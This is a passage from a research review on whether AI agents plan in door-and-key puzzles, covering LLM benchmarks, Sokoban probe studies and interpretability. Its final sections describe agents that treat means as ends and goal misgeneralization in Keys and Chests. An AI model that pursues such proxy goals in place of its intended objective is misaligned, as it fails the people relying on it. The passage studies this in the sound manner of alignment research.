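Small models can still fail. In *Environment-Grounded Automated Prompt Optimization for LLM Game Agents*, Fernandes, Fehring and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model, never managed to put one object next to another with BALROG's standard agent. They then used one prompt to describe the scene and another to choose the action, and had a language model improve both prompts using practice episodes. Success on that task rose to as much as 72.5%. The model's weights stayed the same, but the prompts improved through practice and reward,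 so this is a kind of training on the task.

BALROG's BabyAI tasks test only part of what makes door-and-key puzzles hard. Paglieri and colleagues list navigation and exploration among the skills these tasks require, but not long-term planning or working out how the environment behaves. The text descriptions also give the model much of the information it would otherwise have to read from the grid. GPT-4o's average score across the benchmark fell when the model received an image as well as the text. *SpatialBench* found a similar weakness in Gemini-2.5-Flash, which solved 86% of 5×5 mazes written as a sequence of tokens but only 34% when they were shown as a visual grid.

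Models can also fail to apply a rule that they can state. In the dungeon game NetHack, GPT-4o often died from eating rotten food, although it identified such food as dangerous when asked. Paglieri and colleagues call this a "knowing-doing gap".

### Familiar keys and unfamiliar switches

*Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (2026) compares a familiar mechanism, keys that open doors, with an unfamiliar one, switches that open distant gates. Its 50 mazes, built on MiniGrid, contain various combinations of these objects. A switch is a circle on the floor, and the agent uses it by standing on the circle and choosing toggle. The model sees pictures of the whole maze. The prompt gives it the goal and the available actions but doesn't explain what any object does.

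| Models | Solved, mazes without a switch | Solved, mazes with a switch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Kimi K2.6, Qwen 3.6-27B | 6 of 45 | 0 of 105 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 of 30 | 0 of 70 |

Operating a switch takes about as many actions as using a key. But a key has the same colour as its door, while the switch is a circle with nothing to connect it to the gate. The three older models reached a working switch in 38 of the 105 episodes, and one toggle there would have opened the gate, but they flipped a switch only twice in all 105. Kimi solved one maze that required a key, a door, a second key and a second door, so having several steps in a fixed order was not always the problem.

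The paper concludes that the models failed to discover what switches do. That is plausible, but the test also made the mazes harder by showing their current state only in pictures. In a pilot with 15 other mazes, three models solved 27 of 45 episodes when given a text description of the current state along with the picture, and only 5 without the description. The main test deliberately omitted the description so that models had to work out the effect of each action by comparing pictures.

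A direct check would be to explain the switch in the prompt and see whether the models then use it. In the pilot, models given a prompt that explained every mechanism solved 25 episodes, compared with 27 without the explanation. Those runs included the text descriptions, though, so they don't show whether an explanation would help in the main test.

### When the matching key doesn't work

*EvoBelief* (2026) alters MiniGrid tasks so that knowledge about keys is misleading. The red key matches the door but never opens it. The blue key works for the first 20 episodes, then only the green key works, and the agent is not told about the change.

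The paper's agent keeps written rules about the environment and revises them when the evidence contradicts them. In one run, it failed in episodes 21 and 22, discarded its old evidence about which key worked, and succeeded again in episode 24. A language-model agent can therefore overcome a wrong assumption about keys after a few failures. But this agent has a special procedure for revising its rules, so the result doesn't show that an agent without one would recover as quickly.

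Researchers have also removed the benefit of prior knowledge by changing the names in PlanBench, a collection of classical planning puzzles, while keeping the rules the same. Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026) summarise the results in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*. Language models' plans often looked plausible but broke the rules, especially when the names had no helpful meaning. Later reasoning models did much better but were still unreliable on large puzzles with obscured names. The logic was the same under either set of names, so the models must have relied partly on what the words usually mean.

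### A whole plan or one step at a time?

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues also compared having a model write the whole plan in advance with having it act one step at a time. The tasks included stacking blocks, delivering packages and assigning hospital beds. None involved keys, but many actions were possible only under certain conditions, as with unlocking a door. The model received the task in ordinary language, while a hidden formal description determined whether each action was allowed.

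GPT-4o had the best results in both settings, solving 77.5% of the 40 solvable tasks when it wrote a complete plan and 40% when it acted step by step. The gap is odd because a step-by-step agent can also look up the full task description with four queries, write the whole plan and then carry it out. The call limit was high enough to do this with every successful plan in the experiment.

The agents' behaviour must therefore explain the gap. They could ask for the current state at any time without risk, and were advised to do so when unsure, but they checked it before only 7.3% of their actions. An action that wasn't allowed ended the episode, which happened in about two thirds of the step-by-step attempts at solvable tasks. The researchers suspect that the agents acted before they had a complete plan. The researchers tested only older models without built-in reasoning, so the percentages don't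 describe current models.

The pilot for the switch mazes had the opposite result. The models solved 27 of 45 episodes when they chose one action at a time, 20 when they planned several steps per turn and 11 when they wrote out the entire sequence at the start. Two differences probably explain this. The maze prompts didn't explain the objects, so models that planned ahead had to guess. A useless action in a maze also wastes only a step, and the agent can correct itself after the next observation. DoorKey with a partial view is more like the mazes, because the agent can't write a complete plan before it has seen the key, the door and the goal.

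### Searching a maze without a map

AGI Maze mainly tests search and memory. The agent has to find a key, use it to take the treasure from a chest, and leave through the only exit. Some mazes also require a separate exit key. The map is hidden, and the agent receives a short text after each move. Rivers carry the agent downstream, and pits move it to other pits. The agent picks up and uses keys automatically, so it doesn't need to learn an action like toggle.

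Rodionov (2026), in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, tested GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6-sol on 106 of these mazes. Both models ran inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so they could write programs and keep notes in files. Rodionov compared two forms of *scaffolding*, meaning the prompts, tools and control programs around a model. In the basic version, the prompt told the agent to continue until it had finished. In Stop-and-report, the prompt told it to stop and report whenever it was unsure. A simple program then reminded it of the goal and told it to continue, without giving advice about the maze.

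Solving a maze scores

100 × min(1, (0.7m / a)²)

where a is the number of actions the agent took and m is the benchmark's own limit for that maze. An unsolved maze scores zero. If m is 100, a solution in 70 actions scores 100, one in 100 actions scores 49, and one in 140 scores 25. Some agents first played seven tutorial mazes with open maps.

| Model and reasoning effort | Basic | Stop-and-report | Basic, after tutorials | Stop-and-report, after tutorials |
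| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5, high | 50.9 | 51.6 | 46.7 | 49.2 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 63.3 | 66.7 | 58.4 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, extra high | 60.4 | 63.3 | 62.6 | 65.7 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, maximum | 69.4 | 71.9 | 68.0 | 73.3 |

The best combination solved 85 of the 106 mazes within the benchmark's limit. Stop-and-report raised the average score in seven of eight comparisons but used 7–40% more computation, measured by a weighted count of tokens. The gain may come from the extra reasoning rather than the pauses. The tutorials lowered GPT-5.5's scores in every case, so relevant practice didn't reliably help.

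### ARC-AGI-3: a game without instructions

All these tests give the model a stated goal, but ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, does not. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's technical paper, describes 135 small games, each with several levels. The player sees a 64×64 grid in up to 16 colours and, depending on the game, can use up to five buttons, an undo button and clicks on the grid. The prompt states that the model is playing a game and should win, but the model has to work out what the actions do and what counts as winning.

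The designers also tried to make outside knowledge useless. They excluded letters, numbers and recognisable pictures, giving keys as an example. But one of the games, ls20, still resembles reshaping a key to fit a lock. The player moves around a map and has to bring a symbol to a target. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025), the symbol must first go through various transformations so that it matches.

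As in DoorKey, the player must act in the right order, but it isn't told that the two symbols need to match. The first level of each game is deliberately easy, and in ls20 random play wins it once in 355 attempts. For later levels, the designers required random play to win no more than once in 10,000 attempts.

### Scoring by the number of actions

A player that tries everything may eventually win, so ARC-AGI-3 measures how many actions the player needs. Let h be the number of actions a typical successful person took on a level, and a the number the model took. The level's score is

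(h / a)²

with a cap on the credit for being faster than people. A model that needs twice as many actions as a person gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many would get 1%. In practice, the official test stops a model after five times the human number. Actions spent exploring count as well, but thinking between actions doesn't.

Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15. Winning only the first level at human speed therefore gives 6.7% for that game.

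Ten people tried each candidate game without instructions, and the designers kept a game only if at least two of the ten completed every level. ARC Prize's claim that people can solve 100% of the games means that some people solved each game, not that the average person can solve them all.

### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported that leading AI systems scored 0.26%. The technical paper, dated a month later, lists 0.50% for the best model at release, Claude Opus 4.6. Both scores mean that the models completed almost nothing. On the 55 games in the official test, a model would score roughly 0.26% by completing only the first level of two or three games at human speed.

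GPT-5.5 later scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize staff used AI tools to examine 160 recorded games for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* and checked the findings by hand. They found that the models often noticed what an action did but couldn't turn it into a useful rule. In one game, Opus saw that one button rotated a bucket and another dipped it in paint, but never worked out that it should rotate the bucket before dipping it.

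The models also mistook the games for ones they had learned about in training. GPT-5.5 treated ls20 as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball against bricks, instead of trying to match the symbols. The models brought up other games too, including MiniGrid, which they evidently know about from training, so a language model's success on DoorKey may partly be recall.

Opus also completed the first level of one game in 37 actions while acting on the mistaken theory that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, but Opus kept following the same theory and never recovered.

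Scores rose quickly after that. The table shows selected entries from ARC Prize's *Results*, all from 2026.

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-3 score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 99.95% |
| 28 September | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 72.44% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.46% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% |
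| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100% |

Many smaller or cheaper models still score very low. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.81% in October, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.82%, and Inkling 2 Small scored 2.55% in November.

### How much of the gain was memory?

Part of the apparent jump in ability from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6 comes from the test set-up. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two set-ups. In the Standard set-up, the model carries forward only the notes it writes in its replies and loses the rest of its reasoning after each turn. The Provider Adapter set-up preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses the conversation when it gets too long.

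| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

GPT-6 Astra played the same games in both set-ups, so it could clearly work out nearly all the rules. In the Standard set-up, it often failed to keep or use what it had worked out. More reasoning made up for some of this loss, but made little difference with the Provider Adapter. On games it solved in both set-ups, the model used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter, probably because it didn't have to work out the same things again.

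One odd result fits this explanation. In the Standard set-up, the model did better with no hidden reasoning than with a little, possibly because it did more of its thinking in its visible replies, which the set-up preserves, though ARC Prize doesn't test this.

Rodionov's experiments also suggest that GPT-5.6's official score understates what it could do. With a workspace for files and programs, GPT-5.6-sol scored between 71% and 98% on the 25 public games, depending on its reasoning effort and scaffolding. These games are easier than the private ones in the official test, so the scores aren't directly comparable.

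Memory may also help explain why GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of ARC-AGI-3 but none of the mazes with switches. In the mazes, it received recent pictures and a summary of past events, but none of its earlier reasoning. It could also experiment less in the mazes, because each episode ended after three times the minimum number of actions needed. ARC-AGI-3 allows five times as many actions as people take, and that count already includes the actions they spend exploring.

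### Notes and home-made solvers

In its notes, GPT-6 Astra developed a shorthand for the positions of objects, the rules it had found and the moves it still planned to make. One note reads "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which gives the player's position, what it is carrying and its direction. Nowak describes a state in DoorKey with the same information, plus the condition of the door. Another note lists, in order, three changes to make to two mechanisms.

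In a separate test, ARC Prize let GPT-6 Astra write and run programs. For a maze game with guards, the model wrote a program to find routes, then one for combat and one for moving patrols. It used a fourth to check its predictions against what happened in the game. Whoever wrote the short routine for Unlock already knew the rules, but GPT-6 Astra had to discover the maze game's rules before it could write its solver. This test measures the model and its programs together, and the people who set the human baseline had no such tools.

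With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, the model used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected AI to need much more exploration than people even when it solved a game. But the model's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, while participants received about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

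### What a perfect score leaves open

A model could also improve through training on similar games. The ARC Prize Foundation suspects that this happened with its two earlier benchmarks. In one case, Gemini 3 correctly matched numbers to the puzzles' colours, although the prompt hadn't explained the code. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation keeps the test games private and gives them different mechanics from the public ones. This makes memorising solutions much harder, but practice on many similar games could still have helped.

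ARC Prize doesn't regard a perfect score as proof of general intelligence. Each game has a narrow format, deterministic rules and a fixed goal. Standard DoorKey has the same limits once its layout is fixed. A model that solves either kind of puzzle may still struggle when the same action can have different results, or when it has to decide for itself whether the task is finished.

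## Does solving the task show that the agent plans?

An agent that goes to the key, then to the door and then to the goal may have worked out in advance where these moves would lead. Or it may have learned a chain of responses, in which seeing the key makes it go to the key, and holding the key makes it go to the door. It would make the same moves and get the same score in either case.

### Five responses that solve every layout

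The table gives one such chain for an agent that sees the whole DoorKey grid.

| Situation | Response |
| --- | --- |
| the key is directly ahead | pick it up |
| the key is elsewhere on the floor | move into the key's row, then along it towards the key |
| the agent holds the key and the locked door is directly ahead | toggle |
| the agent holds the key and the locked door is elsewhere | move into the door's row, then right towards the door |
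| the door is open | move right as far as the outer wall, then down to the goal |

On the 6×6 layout from the first section, these responses reach the goal in fifteen moves, the fewest possible. They also work in every other layout, because the left room contains no obstacle except the key, the door is always in the wall to the right, and the goal is always in the bottom right corner. An agent with the usual 7×7 view needs a few more responses to search, such as turning or walking along a wall when it can't see the key or the door.

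An agent that follows this table doesn't need to know that keys open doors or that the goal is behind the door. PPO and DQN can learn such responses, and Laidlaw and colleagues' proof implies that an agent can in principle solve DoorKey without looking ahead.

### DoorKey as a planning problem

In classical planning, a program receives the rules of a task in advance and must find a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before the agent can take it, and effects, which become true afterwards. A description of DoorKey needs only three actions if it ignores the direction the agent faces.

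| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| move from square a to square b | the agent is on a; b is next to a; nothing blocks b | the agent is on b and no longer on a |
| pick up | the agent is next to the key; its hands are empty | the agent holds the key; the key's square is free |
| unlock | the agent is in front of the door and holds the key; the door is locked | the door is open and no longer blocks the way |

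A planner can work backwards from the goal:

1. The agent has to be on the goal square. Every route there from the left room passes through the doorway.
2. To enter the doorway, the agent needs the door to be open. The door starts locked, and only "unlock" changes that.
3. To unlock the door, the agent must be in front of it and hold the key. Only "pick up" gives it the key.
4. To pick up the key, the agent must be next to it with empty hands. Its hands are empty at the start, and it can walk to the key.

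This is the plan when read from the bottom up. In the 6×6 layout, it consists of fifteen actions, made up of eight moves, one pick-up, one unlocking and the five turns that the description leaves out. The BabyAI bot uses the same kind of backward reasoning with its stack of subgoals.

A planner that is given the rules and the goal's location can solve DoorKey by exhaustive search. The 16×16 layout in BRIDGE has about 358,000 states and six actions, so there are about 2.1 million state-action pairs to check, which takes a laptop a few seconds. A learner starts without the rules or the goal's location, so its score on DoorKey mostly measures whether it has found the reward and learned what to do with keys and doors.

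### Tests that could tell the difference

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) set three conditions for planning. The agent must form sequences of possible future actions, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and let them influence what it does. The agent's score measures none of these directly, but several tests provide more evidence.

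| Test | What a pass supports | What a pass leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New layouts | The agent has not just memorised a list of moves. | A chain of responses can pass too. |
| A changed rule | The agent's behaviour depends on what it knows about the rules. | The agent may have quickly learned a new response. |
| Choices that it can't undo | The agent can tell good choices from bad ones before it acts. | It may recognise familiar kinds of dead end without looking ahead. |
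| Extra time before the first move | The agent does useful computation before it acts. | The computation may not involve comparing possible futures. |
| A plan that researchers can read and change | The agent represents future actions and uses them. | It may not have compared this plan with others. |

Trying the agent on new layouts is the most common test for planning, but also the weakest. *Meta-Learning of Structured Task Distributions in Humans and Machines* (2020) shows how two learners can both do reasonably well on new tasks for different reasons. It compared people with a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, on two families of tasks. One family was generated by a set of rules, while the other had similar statistical patterns but no rules. People did better on the tasks with rules, and the network did better on those without.

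A failure on a changed rule can also be ambiguous. Suppose the door is closed but not locked, so the agent can open it without the key. An agent that fetches the key anyway may be following a learned chain, but it may also be planning with incomplete knowledge, because it can't learn from standard DoorKey that some closed doors open without a key. A fair test requires that the agent first be able to learn the new rule.

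### OpenLock: the same lock with the levers moved

The OpenLock experiments test whether a learner can use what it learned about a lock's structure in one room to open the door in another. In *Human Causal Transfer*, Edmonds, Kubricht and colleagues (2018) asked 240 students to escape from virtual rooms, each with a locked door and seven levers. Each attempt allowed three movements, enough to push two levers and try the door, before the room reset. Students had 30 attempts to find every combination that opened the door. They had to discover for themselves that only the grey levers mattered and that the white ones never moved.

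The locks had one of two structures. In a *common-cause* lock, one particular lever has to come first, and then any of the other working levers unlocks the door. In a *common-effect* lock, any of the other working levers can come first, but one particular lever has to come second. Rooms with three working levers have two combinations that unlock the door, and rooms with four working levers have three.

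Some students practised on six three-lever rooms and then tried a four-lever room with either the same structure or the other one. Practice on the same structure helped more, whichever structure the final room had. Both groups had practised for equally long and could have learned that white levers don't matter, so the difference must come from what they had learned about the structure. This means the students did more than memorise lever positions.

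The researchers gave the same rooms to a variant of DQN. It had 300 attempts per room and went through the practice rooms 100 times. That allowed up to 180,000 practice attempts, compared with at most 180 for a student. It found some combinations but didn't form a useful abstraction. In a separate run on four-lever rooms alone, its share of unsuccessful attempts rose during training.

In a follow-up, *Theory-based Causal Transfer*, Edmonds, Ma and colleagues (2019) tested more algorithms, including PPO, with 700 attempts per room and 200 passes through the practice rooms. PPO and two of the others learned to solve four-lever rooms from scratch. By the end of training, PPO needed about 10 attempts for a common-cause room and 25 for a common-effect room. But practicing on three-lever rooms first made the algorithms worse at four-lever rooms in every case except A2C on common-cause locks.

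The researchers also built a program that learns cause and effect and uses a planner to choose its actions. With the same number of attempts as the students, it showed similar patterns of learning and transfer. Knowledge of causal structure combined with planning is therefore enough to produce this behaviour. The result doesn't explain how a learner could acquire the idea of a common cause, because the researchers had given the program both lock structures as possibilities.

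The failures don't show that reinforcement learning in general can't transfer structure. These learners received the state as a list of 16 numbers, in which each lever's position had a fixed place. When the working levers moved, their information arrived at different inputs, so the network had little basis for treating them as the same kind of object. Konidaris and Barto addressed a similar problem by describing objects from the agent's point of view. The DQN variant also had no memory of its own for combinations it had already found, but adding a record of them to its input didn't help.

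### Language models on OpenLock

In *Grounding Before Generalizing* (2026), Xiang, Ma and colleagues tested four language models on the same task. With text descriptions of the room, Gemini-3-Flash always found all three combinations within 30 attempts, while 65% of people did. They then gave the models the solutions to another room with the same structure. The table shows the average number of attempts to find all the combinations.

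| Solver | Without earlier experience | With earlier practice or example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 20.7 | 13.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.8 | 17.4 |
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | 15.7 | 12.9 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 9.1 | 7.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 19.4 | 17.3 |

The improvement was statistically significant only for people and Gemini. People also found the first combination faster, in 5.0 attempts instead of 9.0, while none of the models improved significantly at that stage. Xiang and colleagues conclude that people use their knowledge of the structure immediately, whereas language models must first find a solution in the new room. They call this a fundamental limitation of the models.

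But knowing the structure helps little in finding the first combination, because it doesn't identify which lever plays which role. The students may have gained more from knowing that only grey levers matter. Seven levers can form 42 ordered pairs, three of which open the door. Someone who tries pairs in random order, without repeating any, needs (42 + 1)/(3 + 1), or about 11, attempts on average to find the first. The four grey levers form only 12 pairs, which reduces the average to about 3. The models' example described the solutions by lever position, and the colours could differ between rooms, so the models may not have had this shortcut.

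The structure becomes much more useful once one working combination is known. In a common-cause room, for example, the other two combinations start with the same lever. With one combination known, Gemini needed 1.13 attempts to find the second, compared with 3.30 without that example. The minimum is one, so Gemini was using the structure almost perfectly. The experiment therefore doesn't establish a fundamental limitation, though it does show large differences between models.

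The models did worse when they had to work from images. GPT-5.2's success rate on common-effect locks fell from 66.7% with text to 10.3% with images alone. These are older models, and later ones solved nearly all of ARC-AGI-3, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

Success in OpenLock is better evidence of abstract knowledge than of planning. Someone who transfers the structure has learned more than a list of moves, but each attempt is only three moves long, so it requires little planning.

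### Why Sokoban rewards planning more than DoorKey does

The strongest evidence that trained agents plan comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner that isn't a target makes the level unsolvable. In the experiments below, each level has four boxes and four targets in a playable area of 8×8 squares.

In DoorKey, the agent should always fetch the key first, and a mistake only delays it. In Sokoban, the right push depends on the walls, the other boxes and the pushes that come later. A simple rule such as "push the nearest box to the nearest target" can block a corridor that another box has to pass through. The reward encourages this mistake, because the agent gets 1 point for each box it puts on a target and 10 for completing the level.

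The result about greedy choices would also apply to Sokoban if only completed levels earned a reward. But the agent would have to work out the value of each choice for every new arrangement of boxes and walls, and no short table of responses can do that. Sokoban with boards of any size is PSPACE-complete, so it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the board. An agent that makes good choices on new levels therefore probably has to plan in some way, though it could still rely on learned patterns.

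### An agent without a built-in planner

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a recurrent agent called DRC on Sokoban. The network has no explicit model of the game and no search algorithm. It keeps a set of numbers for every square of the board and updates them repeatedly before each move. The version that worked best across their tasks has three layers, which it runs three times per move.

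After a billion training steps, the DRC agent solved 99% of new levels, compared with 84% for an agent with a built-in model for simulating future moves. But an ordinary convolutional network solved 92%, so a high score on these levels doesn't require DRC's repeated computation.

Guez and colleagues therefore tested for three other signs of planning. One was the ability to generalise from little data. When they trained the agent on only 10,000 levels, its success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on the training levels. For a smaller version of the network, the gap was 33.5 points. They also trained the agent on levels with four boxes and tested it on levels with seven. The larger network's performance fell by 3.5%, and the smaller one's by 18.5%.

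A direct test of planning is to give the agent more time to compute before it acts. In one experiment, the agent had to stay still for up to ten steps at the start of a level while its network kept running. It received no new information during those steps, but its success rate on medium-difficulty levels rose by about five percentage points. A simpler recurrent network didn't improve.

An agent that only reacts to what it sees should not do better after looking at the same board again. But the improvement could also have come from recognising the board slowly rather than from considering future moves. Guez and colleagues deliberately defined planning by behaviour, so their tests couldn't distinguish between these explanations.

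### Reading the plan

Two research teams later examined DRC agents with *probes*, simple classifiers that try to predict something from a network's internal activity. For each square, a probe predicted whether the agent would later push a box off it and, if so, in which direction. Together, these predictions form a map of the boxes' predicted routes. Another probe did the same for the agent's own route.

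A probe might compute a sensible route instead of decoding the network's plan. To check this, Bush and colleagues trained other probes on the board alone. These did much worse, so the network's activity contained information about future moves that a simple probe couldn't get from the board.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) tested their probes on hard levels. The probe for box directions had an F1 score of 86.4 out of 100, and the probe for agent directions had a score of 72.3. F1 combines the share of a probe's predictions that are right with the share of actual moves it finds. The box probe could predict over 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance.

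Bush and colleagues also gave their agent five extra thinking steps. During these steps, the decoded routes became better predictors of the agent's later behavior. In some levels, the network first represented a direct route that was blocked and then replaced it with a longer one that worked. This suggests that it was evaluating its routes, although these examples are qualitative.

### Changing the plan

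A network may contain information that it doesn't use. To find out whether the decoded plan affected behaviour, Bush and colleagues changed it. They designed levels with a short and a long solution, where the agent normally took the short one. Then they altered the network's activity on particular squares:

new activity = old activity + w

Here w is the direction in the network's activity that the probe associates with a particular prediction, such as "a box will move right from here". The researchers marked squares on the short route as ones the agent wouldn't use and added the first step of the long route. An intervention counted as a success if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

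The table gives the success rates in percent. As a control, the researchers also used directions from probes with random weights.

| Layer | Agent's route | Control | Box's route | Control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

Results for the random control probes varied a lot, but the trained probes did much better on average. The decoded plan also changed to follow the new route. This is good evidence that the network uses the plan to choose its moves.

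Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues ran a harder test by changing single moves in ordinary levels, where the new move could ruin the solution. Changing a box's direction had the intended effect in 49.3% of cases. This rose to 82.5% when they tried all three other directions and counted a success if any of them worked without creating an obvious dead end. Many failures were pushes that would have trapped a box, which the network tended to avoid despite the intervention. When they stopped intervening, the network usually formed a better plan and followed it.

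Changes to the agent's own direction worked in only 7.1% of cases, or 20.7% by the more generous measure, compared with over 90% in Bush and colleagues' tests. The rates probably differ because the agent's moves in ordinary levels mostly depend on which box it plans to push. In the levels Bush and colleagues used to test the agent's route, it had to choose between two paths before it reached any boxes, so its own route mattered more.

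### Taking time to think

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues found that six extra thinking steps raised the agent's success rate by 4.7 percentage points, close to Guez and colleagues' result. The extra steps mainly helped the agent avoid early mistakes. In levels that it could solve only with the extra steps, it put the first box on a target about four steps too early when it didn't have them. The decoded plans also became longer and more accurate during the extra steps.

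The agent had also learned to gain time to think by sometimes walking in a small circle without touching a box, even though it lost 0.1 points for every step. Most of these circles came in the first five steps of a level, and giving the agent six extra thinking steps removed about 75% of the early ones. The decoded plan was less accurate than usual when a circle began, and it improved faster while the agent was circling.

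In another experiment, the researchers trained agents that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. These agents often waited instead of circling, so the circles were probably not just aimless wandering.

### Does the network compare different plans?

An agent could build a single plan and improve it without comparing it with another. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues looked for values attached to competing plans but found none, and concluded with low confidence that the network doesn't do an explicit search.

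A follow-up, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, makes a stronger case for search. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied the network's weights as well as its activity. They found sets of numbers, which they call path channels, that directly represent future moves in each direction. The network builds a plan in several ways:

- It starts routes at both the boxes and the targets and extends them one square at a time.
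- At a wall or other obstacle, it produces negative values. These spread back along the route and erase it, so that another route can take over.
- When two directions compete on the same square, the stronger one suppresses the other.

The extension step encodes where a move in each direction leads, so it works like part of a model of the game. The network learned this without being given a model. It chooses between routes more crudely than a textbook planner does. It doesn't add up the moves in each route, and usually favours the shorter one only because it connects a box to a target sooner.

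Removing the stored information from the 59 path channels lowered the success rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other channels. The larger number of path channels explains only part of this gap, because removing the information from 37 randomly chosen path channels still lowered success by 41.3%. The researchers could also change the agent's next move in up to 99.7% of cases using channels that represent only the next action, and in up to 86.3% using channels that represent the planned movements of boxes.

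The researchers found the same main mechanisms in four other networks trained from different random starting points. They also used their understanding of these mechanisms to improve the agent. Making the route-extending connections 1.4 times as strong let a network trained on 10×10 boards solve a 40×40 level.

Together, these studies show that this kind of network meets Bush and colleagues' three conditions for planning, at least in Sokoban. The network's design probably helped, because its numbers are arranged like the squares of the board and it computes several times before each move. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a different network on Sokoban and in a DRC agent on a simplified Pac-Man. They say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

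### Is there similar evidence for door-and-key agents?

No published study appears to have decoded a plan in an agent trained on DoorKey, changed it and shown that the agent followed the new plan. The closest candidate may be an agent that Guez and colleagues trained on Box-World, where opening the wrong box can make the gem unreachable. After 200 million steps, it solved about 80% of levels, while Zambaldi and colleagues' relational agent solved fewer than 10%. But later studies looked for plans in agents trained on Sokoban and Pac-Man, so nobody knows whether the Box-World agent plans the order in which it opens boxes.

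*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* used probes to decode a rough map and sequences of several future actions from GPT-OSS-20B, a language model, as it moved through fully visible grids. The model's internal activity contained more information about the later part of the route before it wrote out its reasoning, and more about the next move afterwards. In grids where it needed a key to open a locked door, the model succeeded every time, and 98.7% of its moves were optimal. Its actions were broadly consistent with the decoded information, but this is weaker evidence of planning than changing a plan and seeing the behaviour change.

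Kobayashi and colleagues influenced their network's behaviour by activating its representation of a subgoal. But an agent that follows a chain of responses also needs to represent its current subgoal, such as getting the key, so this result doesn't show that the network plans beyond that subgoal.

Standard DoorKey is also a poor test of planning because a successful agent always follows the same order: it picks up the key, goes to the door, and then goes to the goal. A probe could learn this order from the agent's behavior even if the agent never represents anything beyond its next move. A better test would have two keys and two doors, with a layout in which only one choice leads to the goal. Before the agent picks up a key, researchers could try to decode which door it intends to use, change that intention, and see whether it picks up the other key.

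## Is the agent pursuing the goal or the key?

In standard DoorKey, the agent always needs the key to reach the goal. It will collect the key whether it values the key only as a way through the door (an *instrumental goal*) or for itself (a *terminal goal*).

Suppose one agent maximises a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, and another maximises the same reward plus 0.5 the first time it picks up the key. On the 6×6 layout from the first section, an agent can hold the key no earlier than step 4 and reach the goal no earlier than step 15. One sequence of fifteen moves achieves both, so both agents follow it. On some other layouts the agents might approach the key from different sides, but both would still fetch it and open the door.

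The value function doesn't settle the question either, because holding the key has a high value both for an agent that pursues the goal and for one that pursues the key. The two behave differently only when the key stops being useful. If the door is already open, the first agent walks straight through, while the second fetches the key first if the detour is short enough.

Even a small reward for the means can lead an agent to abandon the goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes an agent that waits in an ordinary state, passes through an instrumental state with a reward of −1, receives a large reward M in a terminal state, and then starts again. If the wait lasts 100 steps on average, the agent averages about 0.01M per step. If the designer mistakenly gives a reward of M/20 for each step in the instrumental state, the agent does better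 by staying there forever, at 0.05M per step, and never reaching the terminal state again.

In that example the reward is wrong. An agent may also come to treat the means as an end when the reward is right.

### Keys and Chests

Matthew Barnett suggested a test of this in 2019. Langosco, Koch and colleagues built it for *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) by adapting a maze game from the Procgen benchmark. The agent picks up any key it walks over and can carry several. If it is carrying a key when it reaches a chest, it opens the chest and uses up one key. The agent gets a reward for each chest it opens but none for collecting keys.

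The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key could open a chest. The researchers trained the agent with PPO for 200 million steps, then moved it to levels with twice as many keys as chests. The rules and the reward stayed the same, but half the keys were now useless.

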